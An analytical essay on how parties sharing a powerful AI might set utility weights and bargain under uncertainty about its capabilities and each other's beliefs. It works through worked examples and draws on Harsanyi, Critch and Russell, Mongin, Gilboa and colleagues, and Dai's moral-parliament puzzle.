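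With logarithmic utilities, the best plan is an equal split whatever the efficiencies are. If $x$ units go to gardens and gardens are cheap, the sum is

$$\log(3x) + \log(100-x) = \log 3 + \log x + \log(100-x).$$

The AI's skill at making gardens adds the constant $\log 3$, which doesn't affect the best value of $x$. That value would also stay the same if gardens were 30 times as easy to produce. Neither party gives up anything in the unlucky future, and neither has a reason to regret the weights.

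If returns diminish even faster, the AI puts more resources into the good that takes more resources per unit. This happens, for example, if each party's utility is minus one divided by the quantity it gets, so that going from 1 library to 2 matters far more than going from 50 to 100.

| Each party's utility | Units for the cheap good | Lucky party gets | Unlucky party gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 100 | 300 | 0 |
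| Square root of quantity | 75 | 225 | 25 |
| Logarithm of quantity | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Minus one divided by quantity | 37 | 110 | 63 |

In the last row, only the lucky party would have done better under an equal split. If the AI turns out to be efficient at making gardens, Ada gets 110 of them instead of the 150 she would have had under an equal split. She may then regret the agreement, although she will still have more gardens than Ben has libraries.

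The effect of diminishing returns depends on what the parties actually want, so they can't create it by writing square roots into the contract. If Ada and Ben have constant returns, the 75–25 plan gives each an average of 125 instead of 150. They might accept the lower average to avoid a total loss, but in that case they probably didn't have constant returns.

Regret also becomes less likely if the AI faces many separate projects. Suppose the 100 units are spread over ten sites, and each site is equally likely to suit gardens or libraries, independently of the others. Equal weights still give each party an average of 150. The chance that either party ends up with nothing is now about 0.2%, and the chance that either does worse than under an equal split is about 11%. Armstrong's result also holds for a series of projects like this if they are independent. It would fail if, for example, one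 project offered a left shoe and the next a right shoe, because the value of the second shoe would depend on who got the first.

This is less reassuring if an AI's strengths are correlated across projects, as they may be. An AI that is unusually good at designing gardens will probably be good at it on all ten sites. The parties' situation would then be much closer to the original example, where a single uncertain fact decides everything.

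### Keeping the scale fixed

The parties can lose the whole gain if they agree to maximise a sum but recalculate the scale later. This can happen with the zero-one rule, which sets each party's best outcome to 1 and its worst to 0. If the AI applies the rule after learning how efficiently it can produce each good, every division has the same total whichever good is easier to produce, as in the original example. The parties will probably break these ties with an equal split, which returns them to an average of 100 each.

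Square-root utilities remove the tie but don't bring back the gain. If gardens are cheap, the rescaled sum is

$$\frac{\sqrt{3x}}{\sqrt{300}} + \frac{\sqrt{100-x}}{\sqrt{100}} = \frac{\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{100-x}}{10},$$

which is largest at $x = 50$. Rescaling has cancelled the AI's skill at making gardens, and the AI never chooses the 75–25 split that both parties would have preferred in advance.

Economists call the rule that adds up utilities rescaled in this way *relative utilitarian*, and some recommend it for bargaining. Pivato, in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, argues that, under certain conditions, it gives each person the highest expected utility of any rule that doesn't depend on the units used to measure utility. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution*, finds that, unlike the Nash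 and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, it is efficient ex ante when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems.

For Ada and Ben, the rule keeps this advantage if they calculate each party's maximum once, at signing. With even odds and constant returns, each party's maximum is an average of 200. Dividing both utilities by 200 leaves their weights equal, so the AI puts everything into whichever good it makes more efficiently. But if the AI is 90% likely to be better at making gardens, the maximums are 280 gardens and 120 libraries, and one library counts as about 2.3 gardens. That is less than the three gardens the AI could make instead when it is better at gardens, so Ada gets everything in that case and Ben is back to an average of 30 libraries. Rescaling at signing therefore avoids waste but can still produce terms that one party will reject.

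Using money as the common scale can cause the same trouble. If the AI values gardens and libraries at what they cost to build, the exchange rate between them changes with its efficiency, and every division is tied again. Ada and Ben could avoid this by basing the scale on things that already exist when they sign, such as a particular garden and a particular library in their town. Nothing they later learn about the AI would change how much each counts.

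## Agreeing before the AI's total capability is known

Ada and Ben may also have to sign before they know how much the AI can achieve in total. This matters most when one party's wishes take few resources to satisfy and the other's have no limit. Suppose each unit of resources now makes one garden or one library. Ada wants ten gardens and no more, while Ben still wants as many libraries as possible. Both think the AI is equally likely to be weak and control 10 units or strong and control 1,000.

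They could split the units equally, or agree that the AI will build Ada's ten gardens first and use the remaining units for libraries.

| Plan | Weak AI | Strong AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 gardens, 5 libraries | 10 gardens, 500 libraries | Ada gets 75% of what she wants, Ben gets 252.5 libraries |
| Gardens first | 10 gardens, 0 libraries | 10 gardens, 990 libraries | Ada gets 100% of what she wants, Ben gets 495 libraries |

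Both do better on average if gardens come first. But if the AI is weak, Ben gets no libraries, whereas the equal split would have given him five.

### What a party with modest wants can sell

Suppose Ada and Ben each own half of whatever the AI controls. If the AI turns out to be strong, Ada owns 490 units that she has no use for. Ben wants them, but by then he can offer her nothing in return, because she already has everything she wants. All he has that she might want is his half of a weak AI's resources, which is five units, and he can offer that only before they learn how strong the AI is. Trading his five units from a weak AI for her 490 unused units from a strong one leaves him better off on average as long as the chance of a strong AI is above about 1%.

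Ada might simply give Ben her spare units. He would then average 497.5 libraries under the equal split, slightly more than the 495 he gets if gardens come first. So Ben's gain comes entirely from units that would otherwise go unused, and he has to give something up for them only if Ada could refuse to hand them over. If the parties apply the Nash rule once they know the AI's strength, Ben gets the spare units without giving anything up. If they apply it in advance, gardens come first, which lowers Ben's average by 2.5 libraries and raises Ada from 75% to 100% of what she wants. Both results are much better than an even race for control, which would give Ada 50% and Ben 252.5 libraries.

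Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describe a similar bargain on a much larger scale. In their example, most people have fairly ordinary ideas of a good society, and a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia while the minority takes every other galaxy within reach. Each group would then get nearly everything it wants.

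Such a bargain depends on the modest party's wants staying modest. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that even selfish wants can grow without limit. Someone might want twice as many years of bliss, galaxies as collector's items, or more giant artworks than a rival has. People who bargain today might be content with goods that satisfy them quickly, but turn to desires like these once they are very rich. Ada should therefore consider what she would do with 1,000 units before she agrees to ten gardens.

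### Insurance against a weak AI

Few parties have a limit as sharp as Ada's, but a trade is also possible if one party's returns diminish faster than the other's. Forethought's paper on early agreements describes such trades as deals about the "material stakes". In these deals, the parties don't know how many resources there will be, and the one who cares more about each extra unit insures the other against a bad result.

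In its example, Annie and Bob will share either 200 units or 20, with equal chances. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob has logarithmic utility. Without a deal, each gets half. Bob values this gamble only as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units, although his share averages 55. He therefore agrees to give Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she agrees to give him 8 if it is small.

| Terms | If there are 200 units | If there are 20 units | Worth to Annie | Worth to Bob |
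|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 100 each | 10 each | 55 | 31.6 |
| Bob pays 30 or Annie pays 8 | Annie 130, Bob 70 | Annie 2, Bob 18 | 66 | 35.5 |
| Bob pays 34 or Annie pays 10 | Annie 134, Bob 66 | Annie 0, Bob 20 | 67 | 36.3 |

The last row improves on Forethought's terms for both Annie and Bob by giving Bob all 20 units if the total is small. Like Ben, Annie now gets nothing from a weak AI, but the deal is still good for her on average.

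Farmers make a similar trade when they sell wheat before the harvest at a fixed price. The speculator who buys it accepts the risk in return for a higher average profit. Forethought adds that the parties can trade even if they feel the same way about risk, as long as they value resources differently in different circumstances. For example, Clara may care more than David about having resources if it turns out that they can relieve a lot of wild animal suffering. They could agree that David gives Clara resources in that case and that she gives him resources otherwise.

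Private deals of this kind are hard to enforce when the payment must come from wealth nobody has yet. Forethought notes that escrow, where a third party holds the money until the parties meet the terms, can't hold future wealth. Ada and Ben's deal is easier to enforce if the AI reliably follows its goal system, because the AI will control the resources they are trading.

### Tom and Eve

*Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (Dai, 2014) gives a more extreme example. Tom wants to maximize total well-being and cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve cares about herself and prefers to benefit soon. Neither knows how much computation the universe can support. They think there is a 50% chance that the limit is about $10^{120}$ operations, and a 50% chance that it is at least as large as a tower of exponents made of over seven trillion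 threes.

Tom and Eve can both gain from a deal. If the universe can support only $10^{120}$ operations, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it can support the vastly larger number, Eve gives Tom $100,000. Eve gains $450,000 on average. Tom gives up ten times as much as he might receive, but he would use Eve's money to improve the odds of a good future, and far more depends on those odds in the larger universe.

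Dai's puzzle is about a single person who finds both outlooks partly convincing and could settle the conflict with a moral parliament. Delegates who think like Tom would have traded away their votes in a small universe for more votes in a vast one. By 2014, Dai's best guess was that the universe is small, so the delegates who care little about its unused resources should now control the parliament. But Dai had never made any such deal and still cared about those resources. The puzzle is whether someone in this position must act as if the deal had happened.

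Under *updateless decision theory*, the answer seems to be yes. Someone using the theory follows whatever plan would have looked best before they learned which situation they are in. Dai knew of no specific argument against using it here, but found the conclusion counterintuitive. The theory might also be wrong, and nobody had worked out exactly what it implies for humans.

One commenter doubted that a person could keep both sides of the bargain. In a vast universe, you would owe the future extra sacrifices, but giving up too much comfort might make you less productive for years. If you couldn't have made those sacrifices, you owe nothing in a small universe. The commenter also thought that ordinary reasoning could justify much of what the bargain recommends. A philanthropist who divides donations between the near and the distant future should give more to the distant future on learning that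 the universe is vast, because those donations now do more good. This is sensible, but it explains only why spending should shift, not why Tom should give away everything in a small universe.

Another reply was that the parliament might be a bad model of how to think. Dai had also become more sceptical of it, but suspected that other ways of handling moral uncertainty have the same problem. If a person's moral views can't trade with each other, that person may choose one option over another even though none of those views prefers it. If they can trade, Tom's side may end up with no influence in the universe we actually live in.

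Another comment described a general problem with the timing of the parliament's decisions. If the delegates decide one action at a time, they miss trades between decisions, as in Jenny's case. Deciding everything at once makes the parliament even harder to use and requires some way to handle people who later change their moral views. The commenter preferred this second option, perhaps with a branch in the plan for every way those views could change, but called it "even more messy".

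In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai accepted that someone like Tom might reject the argument. The puzzle came up again when richard_ngo (2019) asked for fuller accounts of the model in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* Dai called it a central open problem that philosophers had done very little work on. In one reply, a commenter suggested giving all the delegates the same discount rate, so that they would care equally about the distant future, but suspected that similar problems could appear in another form. That seems right, because Ada and Ben can trade even if they are equally patient. Changing the delegates' values also isn't an option when the parties are real people.

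Real parties can often avoid this puzzle by signing a contract. It returns if Ada and Ben meet only after learning that the AI is weak. Ada could argue that Ben would have agreed to put gardens first, so he should give her all ten units. Ben can reply that he never signed and will get nothing in return. His reply seems strong enough to justify refusing, though it would be weaker if the other possibilities were real places. *Universes can specialize* (2026) argues that many other universes probably exist, and that people with linear values could gain enormously by trading with universes better suited to those values. But inhabitants of different universes can't communicate, so Ben would have to trust that anyone elsewhere was giving him something in return.

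### One scale for every level of capability

Ada and Ben don't need a separate clause for each level of capability, because an AI that maximises the weighted sum will carry out the trade if they fix one scale in advance. Suppose they use the zero-one rule and calculate each party's best result as an average over the weak and strong cases. Ada's best result is 10 gardens and Ben's is 505 libraries, so one garden counts as much as 50.5 libraries. The AI therefore builds Ada's ten gardens first, whether it is weak or strong. If it rescaled after learning that it was weak, every division between gardens and libraries would again score the same.

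Now suppose that Ada has no upper limit but that her utility is the square root of the number of gardens. If the AI controls $C$ units and uses $x$ of them for gardens, and Ada's utility has weight $w$, the AI maximises

$$w\sqrt{x} + (C - x).$$

This is largest when $x = w^2/4$, which doesn't depend on $C$. So Ada gets the same number of units from every AI that controls at least that many, and all the units of an AI that controls fewer.

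The table compares several rules when 10 and 1,000 units are equally likely. Ada's result is the guaranteed number of gardens that she would value as much as the gamble.

| Rule | Ada's units, weak AI | Ada's units, strong AI | Worth to Ada | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even race for control | 10 or 0 | 1,000 or 0 | 76 | 252.5 |
| Equal split | 5 | 500 | 151 | 252.5 |
| Zero-one rule, rescaled in each case | 2.5 | 250 | 76 | 379 |
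| Zero-one rule, fixed over both cases | 10 | 211 | 78 | 395 |
| Weight of 4.5 for Ada | 5 | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Weight of 44 for Ada | 10 | about 480 | 157 | 260 |

Ada and Ben both do better when the zero-one scale is fixed over both cases than when it is rescaled in each. Ada gets all of a weak AI's units, when each extra garden matters a lot to her, and Ben gets more of a strong AI's units. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson finds a related problem for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Several methods that avoid comparing the theories' values directly, including equal variance, can lead that person to make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory.

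A fixed weight can still go badly wrong if the parties choose it with only one level of capability in mind. Suppose Ada and Ben expect a weak AI and settle on a weight of about 4.5, because it splits ten units equally. With this weight, a strong AI would build five gardens and 995 libraries, and an AI with a million units would still build only five gardens.

A weight of 44 is better for both Ada and Ben than the equal split, but they can find it only by considering both cases together. Only weights from about 42.9 to 44.5 are better for both, and this narrow range moves if the odds change. Ada and Ben therefore need a reasonable estimate of how likely each level of capability is before they can choose a good weight.

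### Small chances of an enormous AI

Very unlikely possibilities can dominate the calculation when a party's values have no limit. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the AI will control a trillion units. This raises Ben's best average from 505 libraries to about a million. Ada's best average rises only from about 17.4 to 18.4 because her utility is a square root. Her weight under the zero-one rule fixed over all three cases then rises from 29 to about 54,000.

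With that weight, the AI would devote up to 740 million units to gardens before building any libraries. Ada would get everything from an AI with 10 or 1,000 units, and Ben would almost certainly get nothing. He would still get nearly a million libraries on average, so the plan is excellent by his stated values. Delegates who think like Tom are in much the same position if the universe turns out to be small. If Ben is horrified by the plan, he probably doesn't value the trillionth library as much as the first.

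Ben's unlimited wants can also harm Ada. Suppose again that she wants exactly ten gardens, and that a weak AI can stake its ten units on a project with a one-in-a-million chance of returning a trillion. The project produces about a million libraries on average, so an AI that maximises the weighted sum will take the gamble unless one garden counts for more than about 100,000 libraries. If a garden counts for 50.5 libraries, Ada will almost certainly get no gardens. Raising that weight wouldn't reliably protect her, because a large enough possible prize could outweigh any fixed weight. She would be safer if the agreement required the AI to build her gardens before it gambles.

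The parties are less exposed to remote possibilities when they trade with resources they own. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava values resources 100 times as much in a case with a 10% chance of happening. She and a partner each start with 50 units in every case. She gives the partner six of her units in the likely case in exchange for all of the partner's units in the unlikely one. This raises her expected value from 545 to about 1,040, and her partner's from 50 to 50.4.

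Ava can't do much more than double her result, because her partner has no more units to sell. In a large market, she could concentrate everything she owns on the unlikely case, but she would still gain at most about tenfold, even if she valued resources there $10^{100}$ times as much. A weighted sum has no such limit, so if the prize is large enough, the AI will stake Ada's resources as well as Ben's.

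Averages can also fail to distinguish between shares. Suppose the AI has a 1/2 chance of controlling 2 units, a 1/4 chance of controlling 4, a 1/8 chance of controlling 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one unit to the average, so the average is infinite. Ben would then expect infinitely many libraries from either a 50% share or a 1% share, so he couldn't use averages to choose between them. Ada could still use averages if she wants only ten gardens.

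In the discussion of Dai's puzzle, one commenter argued that any chance of unlimited computation makes the expected amount infinite. Another took this as a reason to give some possibilities a probability of exactly zero.

When choosing their weights, Ada and Ben could ignore the possibility that the AI's capability exceeds a certain limit. This would give them finite numbers to bargain over, and Ben would still get his libraries if the AI turned out to be far above the limit. But if Ada has diminishing returns and a weight of 44, she would get the same 480 gardens whether the AI had a thousand units or a trillion. The AI would also still have a reason to gamble those gardens on a small chance of a huge number of libraries.

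## Agreements between parties who predict different futures

So far, Ada and Ben have wanted different things but agreed about how likely each future is. Parties to a real project would probably disagree about that too. One laboratory might expect the AI to be excellent at biology and poor at engineering, while its partner expects the reverse. Disagreements like this make some deals easier, because each party will give up its share in a future it doesn't expect to happen. But they also make it less clear that a deal everyone wants is a good one.

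### Betting on the colour of a cake

Harsanyi's theorem supports a sum with fixed weights only if everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch and Russell use an example about a cake to show what goes wrong otherwise. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide the cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

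Alice and Bob could tell the robot to cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. Or they could tell it to give the whole cake, worth 30 to either of them, to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects this plan to be worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers it to sharing.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. Suppose it looks at the cake and then maximises $r$ times Alice's utility plus $1-r$ times Bob's. Whatever the cake's colour, giving Alice everything scores $30r$, sharing scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores $30(1-r)$. Bob therefore always gets the whole cake if $r$ is below 1/3, they always share if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and Alice always gets the whole cake if it is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3, the robot could use the colour to choose between sharing and giving Bob everything,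 but Alice would still never get more than half. Likewise, Bob would never get more than half at exactly 2/3. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them with an expected utility of 20 or less.

### How the weights shift

Critch and Russell prove that a plan is Pareto-optimal, when each party judges it by its own beliefs, if and only if there are starting weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ for which the AI always takes the action $a$ that maximises

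$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,E_A[U_A \mid o, a] \;+\; w_B\,P_B(o)\,E_B[U_B \mid o, a].$$

Here $o$ is everything the AI has observed so far. $P_A(o)$ is the probability of those observations under Alice's original beliefs, given the AI's past actions. $E_A[U_A \mid o, a]$ is the utility Alice would expect from the action, given the observations and the rest of the plan. Bob's terms are defined the same way.

The AI uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's beliefs to judge what is good for Bob. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability the party assigned to what the AI saw, so the party that predicts more accurately gains influence.

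Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. We can double these to 0.9 and 0.1 without changing any decision. With these weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, sharing it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3, so Alice gets the whole cake.

Alice and Bob would share the cake if they disagreed less. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, a red cake would move the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice everything would then score 18, less than the 20 from sharing. Diminishing returns limit the betting here, because the second half of the cake is worth less than the first. Ada and Ben have constant returns, so they have no such limit. If Ada were 51% sure of red and Ben 51% sure of green, she would expect 153 gardens from staking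 all 100 units on the colour of a cake, and he would expect 51 libraries. An equal split would give them 150 gardens and 50 libraries, so both would prefer to bet.

The proof begins with the same geometry as Harsanyi's theorem, except that each party's expected utility is calculated using that party's own beliefs. Every Pareto-optimal plan therefore maximises $w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B]$ for some weights, which we can scale to add up to 1.

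Imagine that someone has tossed a hidden coin that favours Alice with probability $w_A$ and Bob with probability $w_B$. The world works as the favoured person believes, and the AI's task is to serve that person. An AI that maximised its expected utility in this situation would maximise the same weighted sum. It would also learn about the coin from its observations. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the probability that the coin favoured Alice given observations $o$ is proportional to $w_A P_A(o)$. An optimal plan for a single decision-maker always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has seen, and writing this out gives the formula above.

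If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$ are always equal. The AI then multiplies both weights by the same number, which doesn't change its decisions, so the rule becomes the usual sum with fixed weights.

The coin is only a device for the proof, but Critch suggests that it may describe a feeling many people have, that they can find answers to moral questions by observing the world. Someone who mixed several outlooks in this way might have that feeling whenever an observation shifted weight towards one outlook's values.

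Neither this theorem nor Harsanyi's determines the starting weights, so the parties have to bargain over them. In the cake example, any starting weight for Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same bet.

### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, restated the theorem and built a small AI that follows it. The AI moves around a simulated grid called FrozenLake. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes its moves always succeed. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 20% chance of sending the AI to the wrong square.

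In the first run, every move succeeded. The AI set off towards goal 2, but after eight moves it turned and went to goal 1. Each success multiplied the first party's weight by 1 and the second party's by 0.8, so eight successes cut the second party's weight, relative to the first's, to about 17% of its initial value.

In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and the AI headed for goal 2. No later observation could have raised that weight again, since zero times anything is zero. A party whose beliefs will go into such a formula should therefore avoid claiming certainty about anything.

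Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing party expected at each point by simulating 100 possible continuations under that party's beliefs. In the first run, the losing party stayed optimistic until the AI turned away from that party's goal, and then its expectations fell sharply. The researchers worried that a party in this position might want to leave the project.

The experiment confirms little more than that the formula can run. Referees pointed out in the published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that the grid has very few states and that the AI always knows where it is, although the theorem also covers cases where it doesn't. One referee doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that favours somebody else. This referee also thought people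 might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough.

A party can sometimes gain by misreporting its beliefs, although another referee hoped that the method would prevent this, because a party gains influence by supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice claims to be only 50% sure that the cake is red, when she is really 90% sure. If it is red, Alice's and Bob's weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1, and she still gets the whole cake. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, which is close enough for the robot to share the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects only 18, less than he would get from always sharing. Critch had already listed false reports of beliefs as an unsolved problem.

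### When agreement depends on a mistake

Alice and Bob both want to bet on the cake, but their probabilities can't both be right. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases like this, where people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons.

In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and welcomes this. The other group loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge. The bridge may still be a good idea, but to find out, the organisation would have to decide which group is right.

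Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6 (about 83%). If each is 85% sure that he will win, both want to fight. If they agreed on each man's chance of winning, at least one of them would back out. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler conclude that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they don't claim that the duel should not take place.

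If Alice's and Bob's utilities are on a common scale, the cake bet also lowers their total utility, whoever is right about the colour. Sharing gives them a total of 40, while the bet gives them 30.

Alice and Bob could reply that the cake is theirs. This defence is reasonable, because Mongin's argument is mainly about what an outside observer should conclude from people's preferences. He separates it from the democratic principle that a group's unanimous decisions should stand, and doesn't think spurious unanimity is enough to overturn that principle. But the defence is much weaker when governments sign on behalf of millions of people, or when those who would bear the loss are too young to have a say. Losses from a bet over the goals of a powerful AI may also be impossible to recover.

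### The no-betting test

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that rejects only some deals between parties with different beliefs, since rejecting all of them would be too strict. A deal passes if everyone it affects prefers it to the alternative, and if there is some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all still prefer it.

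If Alice and Bob assign the same probability $p$ to a red cake, the bet cannot be better than sharing for both of them. Alice gains only if $30p$ is more than 20, so $p$ must be above 2/3, while Bob gains only if $30(1-p)$ is more than 20, so $p$ must be below 1/3.

In an example that passes, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but can't afford the risk. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he doesn't mind risk and puts up the money in return for half the profit. By his estimate, he still gains about $0.8 million on average. Both would want the deal if they shared either estimate, because it works by shifting the risk to Barry, who is better able to bear it.

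Whether Ada and Ben's agreement passes or fails can depend on what they expect. Suppose again that each unit makes either 3 of one good or 1 of the other, and that nobody knows in advance which good will be easier to make. The table shows what the AI does with equal starting weights if Ada is 90% sure it will be one good and Ben is 90% sure it will be the other.

| What they expect | What the AI builds | Each party expects | Each expects from an equal split | Total built |
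|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each expects its own good to be cheap | Only the cheap good | 270 | 140 | 300 |
| Each expects the other's good to be cheap | Only the expensive good | 90 | 60 | 100 |

If each party expects its own good to be cheap, the plan passes the test. Both would also sign this all-or-nothing plan if they agreed that the odds were even.

If each party expects the other's good to be easy to build, the result is absurd. Suppose gardens turn out to be the easy ones. Ben, who wants libraries, predicted this and Ada didn't, so his weight is now nine times hers. That outweighs the AI's ability to build three times as many gardens as libraries, so it builds 100 libraries when it could have built 300 gardens. If libraries are easy to build, it builds 100 gardens. Splitting the resources equally would produce a total of 200 gardens and libraries in either case, yet Ada and Ben both prefer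 this plan, given their own beliefs. The plan fails the test because Ada gains only if the chance that gardens are easy to build is below 25%, and Ben gains only if it is above 75%.

The test is practical because the parties can look for a shared belief using only their utilities, without having to prove what anyone really thinks. An equivalent version requires that, for every way of weighting the parties, the weighted sum of their utilities is higher than under the alternative in at least one possible state of the world. With equal weights, the cake bet scores 15 for either colour and sharing scores 20, so the bet fails.

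But the result depends on what the bet is compared with. If Alice and Bob would otherwise get no cake, the same bet passes the test, because at even odds it is worth 15 to each of them, while getting no cake is worth 0. A party that wanted to gamble could therefore insist on comparing its proposal with having no deal. The test is more useful if the parties also compare each proposal with the best bet-free plan they can find.

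### Combining beliefs and values separately

A more conventional AI would combine the parties' beliefs into one set of probabilities and their wants into one utility function. If it gives Alice and Bob equal weight, it values the bet at 15 and sharing at 20, whatever colour it expects. It therefore has to reject the bet, even though both of its owners prefer it.

This problem is general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) found that Harsanyi's result can't be extended to parties with different beliefs, as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler report. Mongin's theorem assumes that the parties and the AI all maximise expected utility, and that the AI adopts every strict preference the parties share. If the parties' beliefs and values differ enough, the AI must take either its probabilities or its utility function from a single party. If the AI must also be indifferent whenever all the parties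 are, and follow one party's preference when nobody else objects, no such AI is possible. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), Mongin traced the problem to spurious unanimity, where parties agree only because their differences in beliefs and values cancel out.

Critch and Russell's AI avoids the impossibility by keeping each person's beliefs and values together. It calculates Alice's expected utility using Alice's probabilities, and Bob's expected utility using Bob's. This lets it follow every preference the two share, including those they share only because one of them holds a false belief.

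Parties could instead keep beliefs and values separate and let the AI ignore some of their shared preferences. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require the AI to be indifferent between two options if all the parties are indifferent between them and agree on the probabilities of all the relevant outcomes. They prove that the AI meets this requirement exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the parties' probabilities.

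People with identical beliefs may still face difficulties. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* gives another version of the bridge example, in which everyone knows what the bridge will do. The cynics want it because it will destroy the old way of life, the sentimentalists want it because it will help the poor, and each group dislikes the effect the other welcomes. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) reports a further impossibility result for people who think in ranges of probabilities. Even if they all share the same range, a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting their tastes.

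### Settling the disagreement first

If Alice and Bob pool their beliefs by taking a simple average, the robot will treat red and green as equally likely. With equal weights, it will share the cake between them. Each gives up 7 by their own estimate, but neither risks getting no cake.

Averaging people's probabilities can lose information, as Mongin shows with an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each answers 10%, and the average is also 10%. But an observer who knows the setup can work out from these answers that both drew white, so the number is certain to be even.

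To pool their beliefs, the parties must also decide how much each one's beliefs should count, and a party can try to influence the result by misreporting its own. The parties may also refuse to use a pooled estimate when deciding whether to sign. Suppose Ada and Ben are each 80% sure of winning a race to build the AI. Ada will demand 240 gardens and Ben will demand 80 libraries, which together would take 160 units when there are only 100. Pooling their beliefs gives each an even chance of winning and makes an equal split look reasonable, but each still expects to do better by racing.

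Sharing evidence would be better than averaging if it worked. In the urn example, once the two people hear each other's answers, each realises that the other drew white, and their disagreement with the observer disappears. More generally, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities and each one's revised probability is common knowledge between them, the revised probabilities must be equal.

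Real parties may not start with the same probabilities, though, and a state may be unwilling to reveal its evidence about a rival's military AI. Critch suggests that a party could offer useful information in return for a larger weight. That could help, but it would also give the party a reason to keep the information secret until it was offered that weight. Critch and Russell's theorem applies only once the parties know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. If they don't share information first, the AI may settle bets that a short conversation would have prevented.

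The parties could also ignore their own predictions and have the AI use its forecasts for everyone, with a fixed weight on each party's values. This is attractive if the AI will have much better evidence than they do. However, they would have to trust its forecasts before seeing its track record, and whoever trained it might be able to bias those forecasts.

Letting the AI do the forecasting can also become another bet. If Alice is 90% sure of something and trusts the AI to be better informed than she is, she should expect its forecast to be 90% on average. By the same reasoning, Bob, who gives it 10%, should expect an average of 10%. Both may therefore sign an agreement in which the forecast decides who gets more, each expecting to win. They could prevent this by letting the forecasts guide how the AI makes gardens and libraries but not how it divides resources between the two goods. But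 then they would also lose the gains from moving resources to whichever good turns out to take fewer resources to produce.

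## Judging an agreement that looks wrong later

Suppose Ada and Ben signed the plan that puts all resources into whichever good takes fewer resources to make. Gardens turned out to take fewer, so the AI built 300 gardens and no libraries. Ben asks an arbitrator to cancel the agreement.

We can't judge his complaint by the result alone, because a sensible deal and a foolish one can both leave someone with nothing. Forethought distinguishes regretting the result of a deal from regretting the decision to make it. Both sides of a wager know when they agree to it that one of them will lose. It is more worrying if a party later becomes wise enough to see that its reasoning was flawed, whatever the result.

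People may also have grounds to complain about a joint AI if the parties gain or lose power, change their values, or face results that nobody imagined. The arbitrator could ask four questions, and several of the answers may be no.

| Question | Evidence to look for | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Was it reasonable to sign, given what the party could have known? | What the party knew, who advised it, and whether anyone pressured or misled it | Correct or cancel the deal |
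| Would the party still complain if the balance of power were the same as at signing? | Whether the complaint began when that balance changed | Keep the deal |
| Does the party still want what it wanted then? | What changed its mind, and when | Let it use its own share differently, but don't enlarge the share |
| Did the parties consider results of this kind when they set the scale? | Drafts, lists of outcomes and notes of the talks | Settle the missing case and keep the rest |

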